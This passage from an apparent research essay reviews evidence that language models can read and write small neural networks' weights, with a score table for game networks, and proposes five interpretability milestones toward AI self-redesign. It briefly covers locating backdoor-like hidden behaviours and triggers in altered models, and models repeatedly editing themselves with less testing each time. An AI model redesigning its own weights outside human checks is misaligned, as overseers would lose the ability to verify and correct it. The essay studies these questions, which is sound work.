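A related worry is that faithful explanations get more complex as systems do, until they are too complex to use. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. This is a good reason to keep trying, but complete access to a network doesn't guarantee that a short explanation of it exists.

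Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in his team's weight-sparse models. Those models are small and were trained to be legible, so they provide only limited evidence about the networks that companies deploy.

Even if the sceptics are right about whole networks, a system could still redesign itself if it managed to find and improve one important part, such as a planning mechanism.

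### One measured trend

Goworek and colleagues compared several generations of language models at reading and writing small networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could barely read weights. It answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks trained on various games. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, correctly identified 28 of 29 networks. The open Kimi models also improved quickly. Kimi-K3 named the right game in 6 of 12 attempts, and its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, did so in 11.

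Writing improved later. The table shows average scores when each model wrote either a Python program or a network's weights for the same game.

| Model | Released | Breakout program | Breakout network | Asterix program | Asterix network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
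| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

The best Breakout network improved almost fifteenfold in two months, while the best Asterix network improved less than fourfold. Each program score comes from one run, and most network scores come from three to five runs. Some of the differences depend on whether a model finished its answer. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of output tokens in two of its three Breakout attempts, and both counted as zero. The one network it finished scored 336.

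Goworek and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from further training of existing models, rather than from new base models. Companies often change how a model splits text into tokens when they train a new base model, so the team compared token counts for twelve short texts. The counts were the same across three generations of OpenAI models, and also across three recent Claude models. Matching counts don't prove that the models share a base, because a company can reuse its tokenizer in a new one. If the guess is right, reinforcement learning on coding tasks may have improved weight writing as a side effect, and further training on coding might improve it again.

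### Why the trend doesn't extend to frontier models

Every model in the comparison had to write a network of 20,486 weights. The results show how well the models did at that size, but not how large a network they could write or how fast that size might grow. The number of weights would have to double between 25 and 26 times to reach a trillion, which would take about two years if it doubled every month and more than 25 years if it doubled every year.

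The tests can also show little further improvement, because Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 already name the four original games every time. Higher scores on game networks wouldn't show progress on tasks that have no short program, such as recognising handwriting. The MIT group's networks and logs are now public, so future models may do better simply because this material was in their training data.

Cost could be another obstacle. Goworek and colleagues think that running a frontier language model to write weights might cost more than training a network from scratch, which would make the method less useful for recursive self-improvement. A small edit to an existing network could still be cheaper than retraining it, but only if the editor found the right change without many failed attempts.

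These problems make it unwise to predict a date from the trend, but they don't show that redesign is far away. Models learned to write good game networks within about ten months, apparently without anyone training them to do it.

### Milestones for each level of legibility

More useful evidence would come from results on large trained networks. At each of the five levels, it is possible to say roughly what a convincing result would look like:

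1. Predicting what a part does. An independent team chooses neurons at random from a frontier model. AI-written explanations then predict their activity on new text, including text designed to expose mistakes, far better than explanations of random directions do. Goodfire's technical paper could provide a first test.
2. Locating the cause of a behaviour. An AI system receives a mixture of clean and altered models, without knowing how many of each there are. It identifies the altered ones, describes their hidden behaviour and triggers, and finds the weights responsible. Separate sessions point to the same weights, unlike Astra's repairs to Qwen.
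3. Changing it without side effects. A developer releases a large model after editing its weights directly instead of retraining it. The change works however users phrase their requests, and outsiders who search for damage find none. Ho said in 2025 that Goodfire could not yet make edits like this.
4. Redesigning it for the better. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes understanding parts of a network well enough to write their weights by hand. Manifold's revenue question suggests a harder test, which is to erase and rewrite large parts of a model without lowering its performance. For redesign, the new part should also improve the model's reasoning by more than the same amount of compute spent on training would.
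5. Verifying that everything else is unchanged. Before anyone runs the edited model, the editor lists every important way its behaviour will change. Other teams then look for changes missing from the list and find none, even in situations far from the original tests. The edited model goes on to make further edits that pass the same check, with less testing each time.
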